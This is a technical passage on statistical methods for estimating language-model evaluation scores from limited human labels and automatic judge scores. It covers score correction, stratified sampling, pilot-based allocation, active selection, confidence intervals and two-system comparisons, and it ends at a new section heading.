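The difference estimator can have a higher variance than an estimate that ignores the scores. In the earlier example, a judge and human graders each pass 90% of responses and agree on 86% of them. The judge's error is +1 on 7% of responses, −1 on another 7% and 0 on the rest, so the error has a variance of 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the human verdicts. Correcting with this judge would raise the variance of the estimate by 56%.

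The remedy is to apply only part of the correction:

θ̂ = ȳ + b · (s̄_pool − s̄_sample)

A weight of b = 0 gives the plain average and b = 1 gives the difference estimator. The variance is lowest when b equals the covariance of outcome and score divided by the variance of the score, which is the slope of a regression of outcomes on scores. For this judge, the best weight is 0.22, which lowers the variance by 5%, whereas b = 1 raises it. A weight below 1 also helps when a proxy ranks items well but exaggerates the differences between them. If the automatic grader had scored the hard questions at 0.10, the gap between its two scores would be twice the true gap. Full correction would then overshoot and leave the variance no lower than that of the plain average, while b = 0.5 would lower it as much as scores with the true gap would.

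With the best weight, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance remains, the same as with unlimited strata under the linear model. PPI++, an extension of PPI, estimates this weight from the labels. When the evaluator scores a separate sample of N items instead of the whole pool, the average score is uncertain, so the best weight is smaller by a factor of 1 + n/N.

Estimating the weight from the same labels it adjusts adds about 1/n to the relative variance for roughly normal data, where n is the number of labels. With 100 labels, the increase is about 1%, and even a correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance by more than that. With 12 labels, the increase is about 8%, and the correlation has to be nearly 0.3 before correction helps at all.

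### Why correction and stratification overlap

In the example of easy and hard questions, the grader's errors have a variance of 0.0880. Proportional stratification leaves the same variance within strata, so the two methods are equally accurate here. Using both would not improve accuracy further, because there is nothing to correct when every question in a stratum has the same score and the sample's average score always matches the stratum's.

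Real strata contain a range of scores, so correction can still remove a little variance. By the earlier formula, H strata leave a variance of (1 − ρ²) + ρ²/H², and a perfect correction removes only the ρ²/H² term. At ρ = 0.7, correction reduces the remaining variance by 49% with no strata, 19% with two, 4% with five and 1% with ten.

Liu and colleagues measured this overlap on their fully graded preference data. They kept each labelled sample fixed and compared the stratified mean with several corrected versions. The table gives the MSE of each corrected version divided by the MSE of the uncorrected mean from the same strata, as a range over eight combinations of judge and preference target.

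| Score bins in each natural group | A weight fitted in every stratum | A straight line fitted in every natural group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no score strata) | 0.618–0.946 | 0.616–0.945 |
| 5 | 1.000–1.022 | 0.979–1.000 |
| 10 | 1.027–1.086 | 0.992–1.005 |

Without score strata, correction reduced the MSE to between 0.62 and 0.95 of its uncorrected value. Calculations from the same study's results show that ten score strata without correction reduce it to between 0.62 and 0.93 of that value. Either method alone would therefore have given an evaluator almost the entire gain.

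After stratification into ten bins, separate weights made the estimates worse. HelpSteer3 had 40 strata with about 12 labels each, too few to fit a useful weight when so little error remained to correct. To measure the largest possible gain, Liu and colleagues used the complete human grades to calculate the best fixed weight for every stratum. Even these ideal weights lowered the MSE by only 1.00% to 3.48% on the preference data and 1.46% to 5.27% on AttributedQA. Weights that an evaluator could have fitted in practice, shared across strata and shrunk towards zero, changed the MSE by between −2.5% and +0.5%. Curved corrections did no better after ten bins.

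These results apply when the strata and the correction use the same score. A different score can still add information. For example, an evaluator who stratified by one judge's scores could correct the estimate with scores from a better judge that became available after the labelling.

### Combining the two

In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined the methods by applying PPI++ separately within each stratum and weighting the results by stratum size. They reasoned that an automatic grader may be accurate on some kinds of question and poor on others, so a single weight on its scores for the whole pool would be a compromise.

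Combining stratification with score correction is most useful when a judge's bias differs between groups. Suppose human grades have the same average and spread in English and Spanish, and a judge ranks responses perfectly within each language but scores Spanish ones two standard deviations lower. If half the pool is in each language, the judge's correlation with the grades over the whole pool is only 0.71, and correcting with a single weight removes half the variance. Stratifying by language without using the scores removes none, because the average grades are equal. Correcting within each language removes all the variance. In simulations with two strata, Fisch and colleagues also found that when the judge's bias differed between the strata, ordinary PPI++ was barely better than ignoring the judge, while the stratified form was much better.

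They then tried the method on real data, with ten strata based on the automatic score. On AttributedQA, PPI++ narrowed the confidence interval by about 20% compared with human labels alone, and the stratified form by up to 30%. For estimates of the share of spiral galaxies in a set of photographs, the reductions were 25% and 35%. On Seahorse, a set of graded summaries, 300 human ratings combined with automatic scores gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings alone.

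These are large savings, but neither baseline used the scores to choose which items to label, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of correction from that of stratified sampling. Liu and colleagues' results on AttributedQA suggest that a stratified mean of the human labels, without correction, would have achieved most of the savings.

In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Reagan Mozer, Nicole Pashley and Luke Miratrix had ChatGPT score essays that people had already graded, then measured how well a sample of the human grades could recover the result from the full set. They used the difference estimator with a weight of 1. They showed that when the estimate is corrected, stratification helps to the extent that the proxy's *average error* differs between strata.

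ChatGPT's errors did differ between low- and high-scoring essays in the MORE study, a trial of a literacy programme for young children. Among the control group's essays, it overrated the lowest-scoring quarter by 0.46 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.75. High predictions tend to be too high because some of them result partly from errors in the essay's favour. Sorting by predicted score therefore separates essays with different average errors. At the same sensitivity, stratification reduced the share of essays that needed human grading from 22% to 18%.

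The other collection, PERSUADE, contains 25,996 essays by American students in grades six to twelve. ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ones. Mozer and colleagues formed eight strata from four levels of predicted score and two levels of essay length, and sampled 30% of the essays. The paper treats the essays as a sample from a larger population, so some error remains even after people grade every one. Subtracting that part from its reported variances gives the error for the fixed collection:

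| Design | Variance relative to a plain random sample |
|---|---|
| Random sample, corrected | 67% |
| Stratified, proportional allocation, corrected | 40% |
| Stratified, optimal allocation, corrected | 38% |

The figures come from one sample of each design, although 20 repetitions showed a similar pattern. Part of the improvement from 67% to 40% makes up for fixing the weight at 1, because with ρ = 0.67, fitting the weight on the random sample would have left about 55%.

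The published strata also show that the correction contributed little once the sample was stratified. Four of the eight strata, with 83% of the essays, each contain a single predicted score. The proxy is constant within each of them, so the corrected estimate there equals the plain average of the human grades. A stratified mean without correction would have been nearly as accurate.

### Labels go where the errors vary

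Correction changes the best way to divide the label budget. The uncertainty that remains comes from the proxy's errors, so Neyman allocation should use their standard deviation in each stratum in place of that of the outcomes:

n_h ∝ W_h · SD_h(y − b·s)

Suppose two equally large groups of responses have outcomes with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3. Without correction, the more variable group should get about 62 of 100 labels. If a judge predicts that group's outcomes well, leaving errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, but is useless for the other group, the more variable group should get 40 labels and the other 60. This reversal matters mainly for strata such as topics or languages. In a narrow band of scores the proxy hardly varies, so its errors vary about as much as the outcomes, and the allocation is nearly the same with or without correction.

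Optimal allocation gained little on PERSUADE, even though Mozer and colleagues set the quotas using the true error variances, which an evaluator would not have. Most of the strata had similar error variances, and the most variable one held only 2% of the essays. Given the published variances, optimal quotas should reduce the error variance for the fixed collection by about 2% compared with proportional ones. The slightly larger difference in the table is probably due to chance. Mozer and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default.

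In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim approaches the same problem by asking how few human reviews are needed to reach a given precision when a judge's accuracy differs between groups. In her example, a judge scores 500 responses in each of two groups, and its scores explain 80% of the variance in human ratings in the first group and 30% in the second. To match the precision of 200 human reviews without a judge, this design needs at least 94 human reviews, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second.

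Kim contrasts this with a design that reaches the same precision with 150 reviews in the well-predicted group and 45 in the other. That design is a poor comparison because it puts most of the reviews where they are least useful. By her formula, reviewing the same share of each group would take about 101 reviews. So the correction accounts for nearly all of the drop from 200 reviews to 94, and unequal sampling for only about seven reviews. Across the cases she examined, unequal sampling saved at most 12.9%, when the judge explained 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other. When the judge explained 60% and 30%, it saved barely 2%.

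### When the labels already exist

Stratified sampling is impossible once someone has labelled a random sample, so correction is the obvious choice for old data. It also suits an evaluation that measures several qualities at once, because the sample can have only one set of strata, but the evaluator can correct the estimate of each quality with its own proxy. Correction also suits a very small label budget, because a single weight for the whole pool needs fewer labels than ten strata do.

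*Post-stratification* is an alternative that doesn't require choosing a weight. The evaluator sorts the labelled items into strata after sampling and calculates the stratified mean. Each item gets a weight proportional to N_h/n_h, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) sets out, where n_h now depends on chance. In the sample with 84 easy questions and 16 hard ones, the result is 0.8 × 80/84 + 0.2 × 8/16 = 0.862, the same as the difference estimator gave.

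*Conditional inference with a complex sampling* (2012) notes that the information should ideally be used at the sampling stage. In this example, using the scores only after sampling adds little to the variance, about 2%. The increase is larger when there are many strata and few labels. With 20 random labels, a stratum that holds a tenth of the pool has a 12% chance of receiving none, and the evaluator would then have to merge it with a neighbouring stratum.

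Both adjustments require the existing labels to be a random sample. If people labelled only responses that users had complained about, the judge's errors on those responses may differ from its errors elsewhere, and adding their average to the pool's score would then bias the estimate. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* therefore advises researchers to ask whether the labelled errors are representative of the full pool and whether they differ between subgroups. An evaluator can compare the scores of labelled and unlabelled items, but this is only a partial check because similar scores do not guarantee similar errors, and nobody can observe the errors on unlabelled items.

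### Trading some bias for lower variance

The methods above are unbiased, or nearly so when they fit a weight. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give up this property to reduce the variance. Their *constrained maximum likelihood* method applies to pass/fail outcomes and models the judge's mistakes directly. If θ is the true failure rate, the judge flags a share of responses equal to

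FPR + (TPR − FPR) · θ

where TPR is the share of true failures that it flags and FPR is the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. A judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% that flags 14% of the pool implies a failure rate of 12%. If its FPR is really 3%, the same 14% implies 14.3%. A few dozen human labels leave both rates uncertain, and this uncertainty passes into the estimate.

The method uses the human labels to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, by default a 75% interval. It then finds the failure rate and judge error rates that make all the human and judge labels most probable, while keeping the judge's rates inside their ranges. These limits prevent a small, unusual sample from pulling the estimate far off. They also introduce bias when a true rate lies outside its range, which happens fairly often with a 75% interval.

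On a set of toxic comments and a set of responses people had graded for safety, the method lowered the MSE by up to about 9% compared with unstratified methods such as PPI++. A version with strata based on the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 23% on the comments and just over 30% on the safety data. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

The gains from constraining the judge's rates may not last as the sample grows. Shen and colleagues analysed a simpler version that fixes the rates at assumed values. If those values are slightly wrong, they cause a bias that remains however many labels the evaluator collects, while the variance advantage shrinks in proportion to the sample size. Beyond some point the unconstrained method is more accurate. Ranges calculated from the labels should reduce this problem because they become narrower and better centred as labels accumulate,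 but the theory does not cover ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate.

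## Pilot samples, adaptive selection and confidence intervals

Quotas guessed from proxy scores fail when outcomes vary among items with confident scores. Labeling a small batch first might show where this happens, and an evaluator could use the results to allocate the remaining labels. But a small batch gives a poor estimate of variation. Once outcomes influence the sampling, the usual average can also be biased and the usual confidence interval too narrow.

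### Allocating labels after a pilot

Two-stage allocation keeps the strata fixed and divides the labelling into two rounds:

1. Label a *pilot* of m_h randomly chosen items in each stratum, usually in proportion to stratum size.
2. Estimate S_h from the standard deviation of the pilot outcomes in each stratum.
3. Put these estimates into the Neyman formula, and draw the remaining labels at random from the unlabelled items so that the totals come as close to the formula as possible.

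In the running example of 800 easy and 200 hard questions, a pilot of 20 labels would contain 16 easy questions and 4 hard ones. Suppose the model fails one of the easy questions and two of the hard ones. The estimated standard deviations are 0.25 and 0.58, and the formula divides the 100 labels into 63 easy and 37 hard, which is close to the best division of 64 and 36.

If the true failure rate on easy questions is 5%, a sample of 16 contains no failures 44% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula allocates all 80 remaining labels to the hard questions. The easy questions, which make up four-fifths of the pool, would have only 16 labels.

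### How far to trust a small pilot

Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, compared quotas set from a pilot with an equal split in experiments with two treatment arms. The variance formula for these experiments is the same as for two equally large strata, and an equal split corresponds to proportional allocation. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the pilot-based quotas did worse whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. A pilot of 50 narrowed this range to between 0.81 and 1.23.

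Strata with success rates of 50% and 80% have standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.40, a ratio of 0.80. If the same limits held for pass/fail outcomes, a pilot of 20 would make the estimate for such a pool worse. Cai and Rafi also found that pilots need to be larger when outcomes are heavy-tailed, with occasional extreme values. A stratum where almost every item passes is similar, because a few failures account for all its variation.

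To limit the effect of inaccurate pilot estimates, *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) proposes calculating a confidence interval for each standard deviation and using its midpoint, rather than a single estimate, in the Neyman formula. With little data, the intervals are wide, so the midpoints are similar and the quotas stay close to those for equal standard deviations. As the pilot grows, the quotas approach the true Neyman allocation.

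Suppose the pilot has no failures among the 16 easy questions and two among the 4 hard ones. An exact 95% interval for the easy failure rate runs from 0 to 21%, so the standard deviation could be from 0 to 0.40, with a midpoint of 0.20. For the hard questions, the range is 0.25 to 0.50 and the midpoint is 0.38. Allocating by these midpoints gives totals of 68 easy labels and 32 hard ones, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Using the pilot's estimates directly would leave the easy questions with only their 16 pilot labels, because their estimated standard deviation is zero.

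In Yamin's simulations, based on four published field experiments, using a 30-observation pilot directly gave an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, because a group whose pilot outcomes were all identical could be given zero observations in the main experiment. In the stratified setting, using the pilot directly gave an average loss of 72% relative to the best allocation, while ignoring the pilot gave a loss of under 6%. The midpoint rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than ignoring the pilot.

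Yamin also suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations from a total budget of n, which means 100 observations for a budget of 1,000 and about 40 for a budget of 250. The suggestion comes from a worst-case analysis of two treatment arms. A pilot of that size would probably be less useful with many strata, since 40 labels spread over ten strata would leave four in each.

### Combining the two rounds of labels

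The obvious estimate pools both rounds and takes the plain average of all the labels in each stratum. This average is unbiased if the evaluator fixed both rounds' quotas in advance. It becomes biased when the pilot outcomes determine how many labels follow. Suppose the evaluator labels no more easy questions after a pilot without failures, and 48 more after a pilot with at least one:

| Pilot of 16 easy questions | How often | Average pilot score | Further labels | Average pooled score |
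|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 44% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| At least one failure | 56% | 91.1% | 48 | 94.0% |

Over repeated samples, the pooled score for easy questions averages about 96.6%, although the true rate is 95%. The estimate for the whole pool is about 1.3 points too high. This happens because further labels reduce the error when a pilot happens to contain too many failures, but not when it contains too few.

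An unbiased alternative counts each pilot item as known and uses the later labels to estimate only the rest of the stratum:

C_h = [ m_h · ȳ_pilot + (N_h − m_h) · ȳ_later ] / N_h

The later labels are a random sample of the remaining items whatever the pilot showed, so their average is unbiased for those items, provided every stratum gets at least one later label. The pilot labels get little weight, however. The 16 easy pilot questions get 2% of their stratum's weight, even if they make up a fifth of its labels. Under proportional allocation, a pilot of P labels multiplies the variance by (1 − P/N) / (1 − P/n). If the pilot takes a fifth of the budget and the budget covers a quarter of the pool, the variance rises by 19% (0.95/0.80).

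Yang Liu and colleagues avoid that loss with a combination whose weights are fixed before the pilot:

λ_h · ȳ_pilot + (1 − λ_h) · C_h

In a large pool, λ_h is the pilot's share of the stratum's planned labels, here a fifth. The pilot average and C_h are both unbiased over repeated samples, so combining them with fixed weights is unbiased too. If the evaluator keeps to the planned quotas, the result equals the plain average of all the labels.

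Fixed weights can produce a large variance when the learned quotas are far from the planned ones. If a pilot finds no failures and only two further labels are then assigned to the easy questions, those two still carry four-fifths of the stratum's weight. They alone would contribute about 10 points of standard error to the pool estimate, whose standard error under proportional allocation is 3 points. In such cases, the evaluator has to accept either this larger variance or some bias from pooling.

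### Learned quotas on human grades

Yang Liu and colleagues tested pilot samples on their fully graded datasets. For each of the 19 AttributedQA systems, they used 50 of the 250 labels as a pilot, five from each of ten strata. They then set the later quotas according to how much the human grades differed from the automatic scores in the pilot. To moderate the quotas, they used the square root of the estimated standard deviation, so a fourfold difference in standard deviation between strata produced only a twofold difference in sampling rates.

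With the pooled average, these learned quotas gave a lower MSE than a one-stage proportional sample for 14 of the 19 systems, despite a bias of up to 1.8 points. They did so for one system with the fixed-weight combination and for none with C_h alone. When both designs used the pooled average, learned quotas had a higher MSE for all 19 systems than score-only quotas, which ignore the pilot outcomes.

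In this test, score-only quotas beat proportional allocation for 17 systems, compared with 13 in the earlier test without a pilot. The score-only rule did not use the pilot's outcomes, so the improvement probably came from the pilot's proportional allocation, which guaranteed every stratum about a fifth of its proportional quota. For Post + reranking, where overconfident scores had raised the MSE by 72%, the increase fell to 25%. An evaluator can get the same protection without a separate round of labelling by setting a minimum quota for each stratum.

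Averaging the learned and score-only quotas worked better than using either alone. The averaged quotas had a lower MSE than score-only quotas for 17 of the 19 systems (all except the two with reranking), with a median MSE ratio of 0.926. Averaging the learned quotas with proportional ones beat score-only quotas for only eight systems, so the pilot was most useful for adjusting quotas based on scores that already contained information about where outcomes varied.

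On people's preferences between chatbot responses, however, the average of learned and score-only quotas beat score-only quotas in just one of eight configurations. Learned quotas alone never improved on proportional allocation there and raised the MSE by up to 60%. This fits the earlier finding that even perfect quotas would have helped little on most of the preference data. If the strata have similar standard deviations, a pilot mostly adds noise to the quotas.

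A pilot also takes up labels and time. If each of the two rounds needs at least two labels per stratum to estimate variation, a design with H strata needs at least 4H labels, or 160 for 40 strata. The annotators have to come back for the second round.

### Selecting items one at a time

Within a stratum, every item has the same chance of selection. *Active* methods instead give each item its own probability, based on how informative its label is likely to be. According to Zeli Liu and colleagues, Kossen and colleagues introduced active testing in 2021, using a surrogate model to choose items. Berrada and colleagues extended it to language models in 2025 with a surrogate that does not need retraining after each label. *Active statistical inference*, which Zrnic and Candès published in 2024, collects human labels more often where an automatic prediction is uncertain. It also uses the predictions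 to correct the estimate, as prediction-powered inference does.

Unequal selection would bias a plain average towards the kinds of item that the method prefers. *Importance weights* remove this bias by dividing each outcome by its item's probability of selection, πᵢ. When the items are selected independently, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers the labelled items. Item i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then contributes yᵢ/πᵢ, so its average contribution is yᵢ. In active statistical inference the weights apply to the errors of the scores, and the pool's average score is added back:

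θ̂ = s̄_pool + (1/N) · Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)/πᵢ

Methods that select items in sequence without replacement use more complicated weights for the same purpose.

The variance is lowest when πᵢ is proportional to the size of the error yᵢ − sᵢ, but the evaluator doesn't know the errors and has to guess them from the surrogate. A wrong guess can make the variance higher than it would be if every item had the same chance of selection. Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate a failure rate from about 100 labels in a pool of 1,000, and gives a group of questions a 1% chance of selection instead of 10% because the surrogate's predictions for them are very confident. If the target model fails ten of these questions, they add one point to the true failure rate. In 90% of samples, none of the ten is selected and the estimate omits that point. When one of them is selected, it has a weight of 100 and raises the estimated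 failure rate by ten points. These ten questions add 3.1 points of standard error, compared with 0.9 points if every item had a 10% chance.

Zeli Liu and colleagues say their importance-weighted estimates failed because the surrogate and target disagreed in this way. Their language models were often overconfident, so the uncertainty scores fell within a narrow range, and the surrogate's uncertainty was only moderately correlated with the target's.

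*RobustASI*, a later version of active statistical inference, uses a pilot sample to decide how far to move the uncertainty-based sampling probabilities towards uniform. If an item's uncertainty-based probability is 1% and its uniform probability is 10%, a halfway setting gives their geometric mean, 3.2%. An unexpected failure on that item then has a weight of about 32 instead of 100.

Yang Liu and colleagues adapted RobustASI to their fixed pools and compared it with two alternatives on 19 AttributedQA systems. RobustASI had a lower MSE for 18 of the systems than a method that used the same pilot and correction but selected the remaining items uniformly. It had a lower MSE than the proportional stratified mean with ten score strata for only four systems. An earlier form of active statistical inference, modified to stay within the budget, had a lower MSE than the stratified mean for seven.

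Selective labelling helped, but stratification usually made better use of the same scores. Part of RobustASI's disadvantage comes from its pilot, whose 32 labels represent only their own items, as in C_h. By the formula for that estimate, this raises the variance by about 11%. RobustASI also draws items independently, so its total number of labels varies between runs, and it exceeded the budget of 250 in about 48% of them. Adjusting for the labels actually used did not change the number of systems on which RobustASI won.

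Selecting items with unequal probabilities within strata made little difference. With proportional quotas and no score correction, the MSE was between 0.95 and 1.02 times that of equal-chance sampling within the same strata. Items in the same stratum already have similar scores, so the scores are of little further use in choosing which to label.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Some methods also use the results to determine when to stop, for example by labelling items until the confidence interval is narrower than a chosen width. An ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage when the sample size is fixed in advance. If an evaluator recalculates it after every label, sampling is more likely to stop when the observed variation happens to be too low, and the final interval then misses the true value more than 5% of the time.

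*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has evaluated 304 models on Chinese-language tasks. Its strata are areas of capability. It first labels a 5% pilot sample from each, then applies cost-weighted Neyman allocation, and it stops sampling a stratum once that stratum's confidence interval is narrow enough. *ReLE* reports a 70% reduction in cost and, in a check on 50 of the models, a correlation of 0.96 between its rankings and those from full evaluation.

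That correlation was observed for rankings and does not guarantee that any one model's score is accurate. ReLE's stopping rule uses the Hoeffding–Serfling bound, which limits the chance of a large error at a given sample size without assuming normally distributed outcomes. The published bound does not depend on how much the outcomes vary, so a margin of five points at 95% confidence in a very large stratum requires about 740 labels even if every outcome is the same. The paper nevertheless says the system stops earlier for stable models, and it gives no proof that covers repeated checks of an interval based on observed variation.

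*CELEUS* (2026) constructs a confidence interval that remains valid whenever the evaluator stops labeling. After each new label, it forms an unbiased estimate of the pool average from the known outcomes, the surrogate's scores for the remaining items, and an importance-weighted correction. It then tests every possible value of the average with a series of imaginary bets. Each series starts with $1 and consists of bets that later estimates will differ from the value being tested. If that value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval contains the values whose series have not reached $20, so the chance that it ever excludes the true average is at most 5%.

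Every remaining item keeps at least 40% of the probability it would have under uniform selection, which limits its importance weight to 2.5 times the uniform weight. A poor surrogate makes the method slower but does not invalidate the guarantee.

On three large benchmarks with pools of 68,000 to 128,000 items, *CELEUS* needed 3,156 to 5,840 labels for an interval five points wide from end to end. This was 54% to 62% fewer than a sequential method that used uniform sampling and no surrogate. A simple random sample of fixed size would need at most about 1,540 labels for an ordinary interval of the same width. *CELEUS* needs more because its guarantee holds whenever the evaluator stops and does not rely on a normal approximation. An evaluator who can fix the sample size in advance may not need either property. The method also requires the target model's answers to the whole pool, so it saves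 on grading but not on running the model.

Cer-Eval, another sequential method, redraws its groups as labels come in and lacks such a guarantee. In a simulated test from the *CELEUS* experiments, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

### The interval for a stratified mean

With strata and quotas fixed in advance, the usual 95% confidence interval is

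θ̂ ± 1.96 · √V̂, where V̂ = Σ W_h² · (1 − n_h/N_h) · s_h² / n_h

Here s_h² is the variance of the observed outcomes in stratum h, calculated with n_h − 1 in the denominator. In the earlier proportional sample, the model got 78 of 80 easy questions and 9 of 20 hard ones right, so the observed variances are 0.025 and 0.261. With a tenth of each stratum sampled, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from 82% to 92% around an estimate of 87%.

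The interval is least reliable when some strata have very few labels. Two pass/fail labels either match, giving a variance estimate of 0, or differ, giving 0.5. If 90% of the items in the stratum pass, the two labels differ 18% of the time, so the variance estimate averages 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, which is the true variance. But any single estimate is either zero (82% of the time) or more than five times the true value (18%).

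Averaging over many strata reduces this problem but does not remove it. With ten equally large strata of this kind and two labels in each, the overall variance estimate is at most 56% of the true value in 44% of samples. In 14% of samples, the two labels agree in every stratum, so the interval has zero width. More labels help, but a stratum with a very low failure rate can still show no variation in a larger sample, and such cases need a different method for computing the interval.

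An unbiased variance estimate can give confidence intervals with too little coverage, because underestimating the variance lowers coverage more than overestimating it raises coverage. For a normally distributed estimate, a nominal 95% interval based on half the true variance has about 83% coverage, 12 points too low. An interval based on twice the true variance has 99.4% coverage, only about 4 points above the nominal level.

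### Coverage in repeated samples

Yang Liu and colleagues measured the coverage of nominal 95% intervals by drawing thousands of samples from each fully graded pool. The results below are for 250 labels per AttributedQA system.

| Later quotas | How the two rounds were combined | Coverage across 19 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | Pooled | 93.8–95.1% |
| Learned | Pooled | 75.2–91.2% |
| Learned | Fixed-weight combination | 85.0–93.0% |
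| Average of learned and proportional | Pooled | 92.2–94.0% |
| Average of learned and score-only | Pooled | 88.1–93.5% |

Confidence intervals from score-only quotas had close to 95% coverage because the pilot outcomes did not affect the quotas. Averaging learned and score-only quotas gave the lowest MSE for most systems, but coverage was clearly worse, so this design was a poor choice for anyone who needed to report an ordinary confidence interval.

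The intervals from the fixed-weight combination had too little coverage, even though its estimate and its variance estimate were both unbiased. The average variance estimate was within 1% of the true variance for every system, but the median was only 55% to 75% of it. Coverage rose to between 94.0% and 95.2% when the intervals used the true variance with the same estimates, so unstable variance estimates were the main cause of the low coverage.

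The pooled average was biased, and its estimated variance was too small. Using the true variance raised the coverage of its confidence intervals to between 86.8% and 95.1%, and also subtracting the known bias brought coverage to about 95% for every system. An evaluator who widened the intervals without correcting the bias would still centre them on a biased estimate.

Coverage can also be poor without a pilot. With 100 labels and fixed score-only quotas, the intervals for Post + reranking had 85.5% coverage. The highest-scoring stratum received five labels when the total was 250, so it probably received about two here. At its true success rate of 77%, two labels would agree about 65% of the time, and the stratum would then appear to have no variation.

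### Getting reliable intervals

The simplest way to avoid the problems caused by a pilot is to fix the strata and quotas before labelling begins. If some strata would receive only two or three labels, the evaluator can merge neighbouring strata or move labels to them from better-sampled ones. Merging loses little accuracy when the budget is small, as in the HelpSteer3 results with 100 labels.

Merging strata has limited value if every stratum is still small. With 20 labels, merging ten strata into five increases the *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information about variation, from 10 to 15. Survey statisticians often account for low degrees of freedom by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, which is 2.23 for 10 degrees of freedom and 2.13 for 15. A larger multiplier cannot widen an interval whose estimated variance is zero, and it does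 not account for a large stratum that appears to have no variation.

An evaluator with a fully labelled pool from an earlier model can test the whole procedure in advance:

1. Hide the old labels, and form the strata from the old model's proxy scores.
2. Draw a sample with the planned quotas, including any pilot and the rule for using its outcomes, and calculate the estimate and its interval.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and count how often the interval contains the known average.

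With 2,000 repetitions, the measured coverage has a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is small enough to distinguish 95% from 88%. If coverage is too low, the evaluator should check for bias by comparing the average estimate with the known average, and then compare the median variance estimate with the actual variance of the estimates. The replay needs no new labels, but it is informative only insofar as the old outcomes resemble the new ones. If the new model fails much less often, more strata will appear to have no variation, and its intervals may have lower coverage than in the replay.

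## Comparing systems or treatments

To decide which of two systems is better, an evaluator needs to estimate the difference between their scores. A proxy that improves the estimate of each score may not improve the estimate of the difference. If both systems can run on the same item, a useful proxy predicts where they disagree. If each item can be tested only once, as when the test breaks the specimen, a useful proxy predicts the item's result under either system or treatment.

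### Two systems on the same items

Let aᵢ be system A's outcome on item i, bᵢ system B's outcome, and dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. The gap between the systems' pool averages equals the average of the dᵢ, so the theory for a single score also applies to the gap, with dᵢ as the outcome. If both systems answer the same n randomly chosen items from a large pool, the estimated gap has variance

Var(d̄) = (S_A² + S_B² − 2·S_AB) / n

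where S_AB is the covariance between the two systems' outcomes. When the systems tend to pass and fail the same items, S_AB is positive and part of the error cancels.

For pass/fail outcomes, dᵢ is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. Write D for the share of items that exactly one system passes, and δ for the true gap. The square of dᵢ is 1 on those items and 0 on the rest, so its average is D, and

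S_d² = D − δ²

If two equally good systems disagree on 12% of items, the per-item difference in their scores has a variance of 0.12. With 100 shared items, the standard error of the gap is 3.5 points, and the smallest reliably detectable gap, at 2.8 standard errors, is 9.7 points. Drawing a separate random sample of 100 items for each system also uses 200 labels, but with success rates near 86%, the standard error rises to 4.9 points and the smallest detectable gap to about 14.

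Testing both systems on the same items removes the same error as stratifying by difficulty. In the pool of 800 easy and 200 hard questions, suppose that both systems pass 95% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and that within each group they fail independently. They disagree on 9.5% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 17.6% overall. Because the systems are equally accurate, the per-question variance of the difference between them equals this disagreement rate, 0.176. With separate random samples, it would be the sum of their individual variances, 0.241. Sharing items therefore lowers the variance by 0.065, twice the between-stratum variance of 0.0324 that stratification removed from a single system's score. Adding proportional stratification by difficulty would not lower it further, because the true gap between the systems is zero in both groups.

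### Proxies for disagreement

In this example, a proxy that identifies the hard questions perfectly has a correlation of 0.52 with each system's outcomes but zero with the gap. It is still somewhat useful for setting quotas, because the systems disagree more often on hard questions. Neyman allocation based on the disagreement rates would reduce the variance of the gap by 14%.

Proportional stratification helps only when the average gap between the systems differs across strata. Suppose A is 20 points better on coding questions and B is 20 points better on translation, each topic makes up half the pool, and the systems disagree on 30% of items. Even with this large difference between topics, stratifying by topic reduces the variance of the per-item score difference by only 13%, from 0.30 to 0.26.

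For questions with a single short answer, the evaluator can get a much better proxy by checking whether the two systems gave the same answer. Identical answers get identical grades, so dᵢ is zero and nobody needs to grade them. Take the two systems that disagree in outcome on 12% of items, and suppose that they give different answers to 20% of the questions. (On the other 8%, both answers are wrong.) If the evaluator draws all 100 items from that fifth of the pool, the variance of dᵢ there is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, and the standard error is

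0.2 × √(0.6 / 100) = 1.5 points

The smallest reliably detectable gap falls from 9.7 points to 4.3. The evaluator has to run both systems on the whole pool first, so the method reduces only the grading. The labels cannot be used to estimate either system's own success rate, because they cover only questions on which the systems' answers differed.

Open-ended responses are almost never identical, so the evaluator has to use something like the difference between a judge's scores for the two responses. The judge's accuracy on individual responses is a poor predictor of how well this will work. If that accuracy comes mainly from detecting hard questions, the two scores will rise and fall together, and their difference will be mostly noise. Difficulty ratings from earlier models are similarly limited because both systems get the same rating on each question, which can suggest where they might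 disagree but not which will do better.

### Choosing the best of 19 systems

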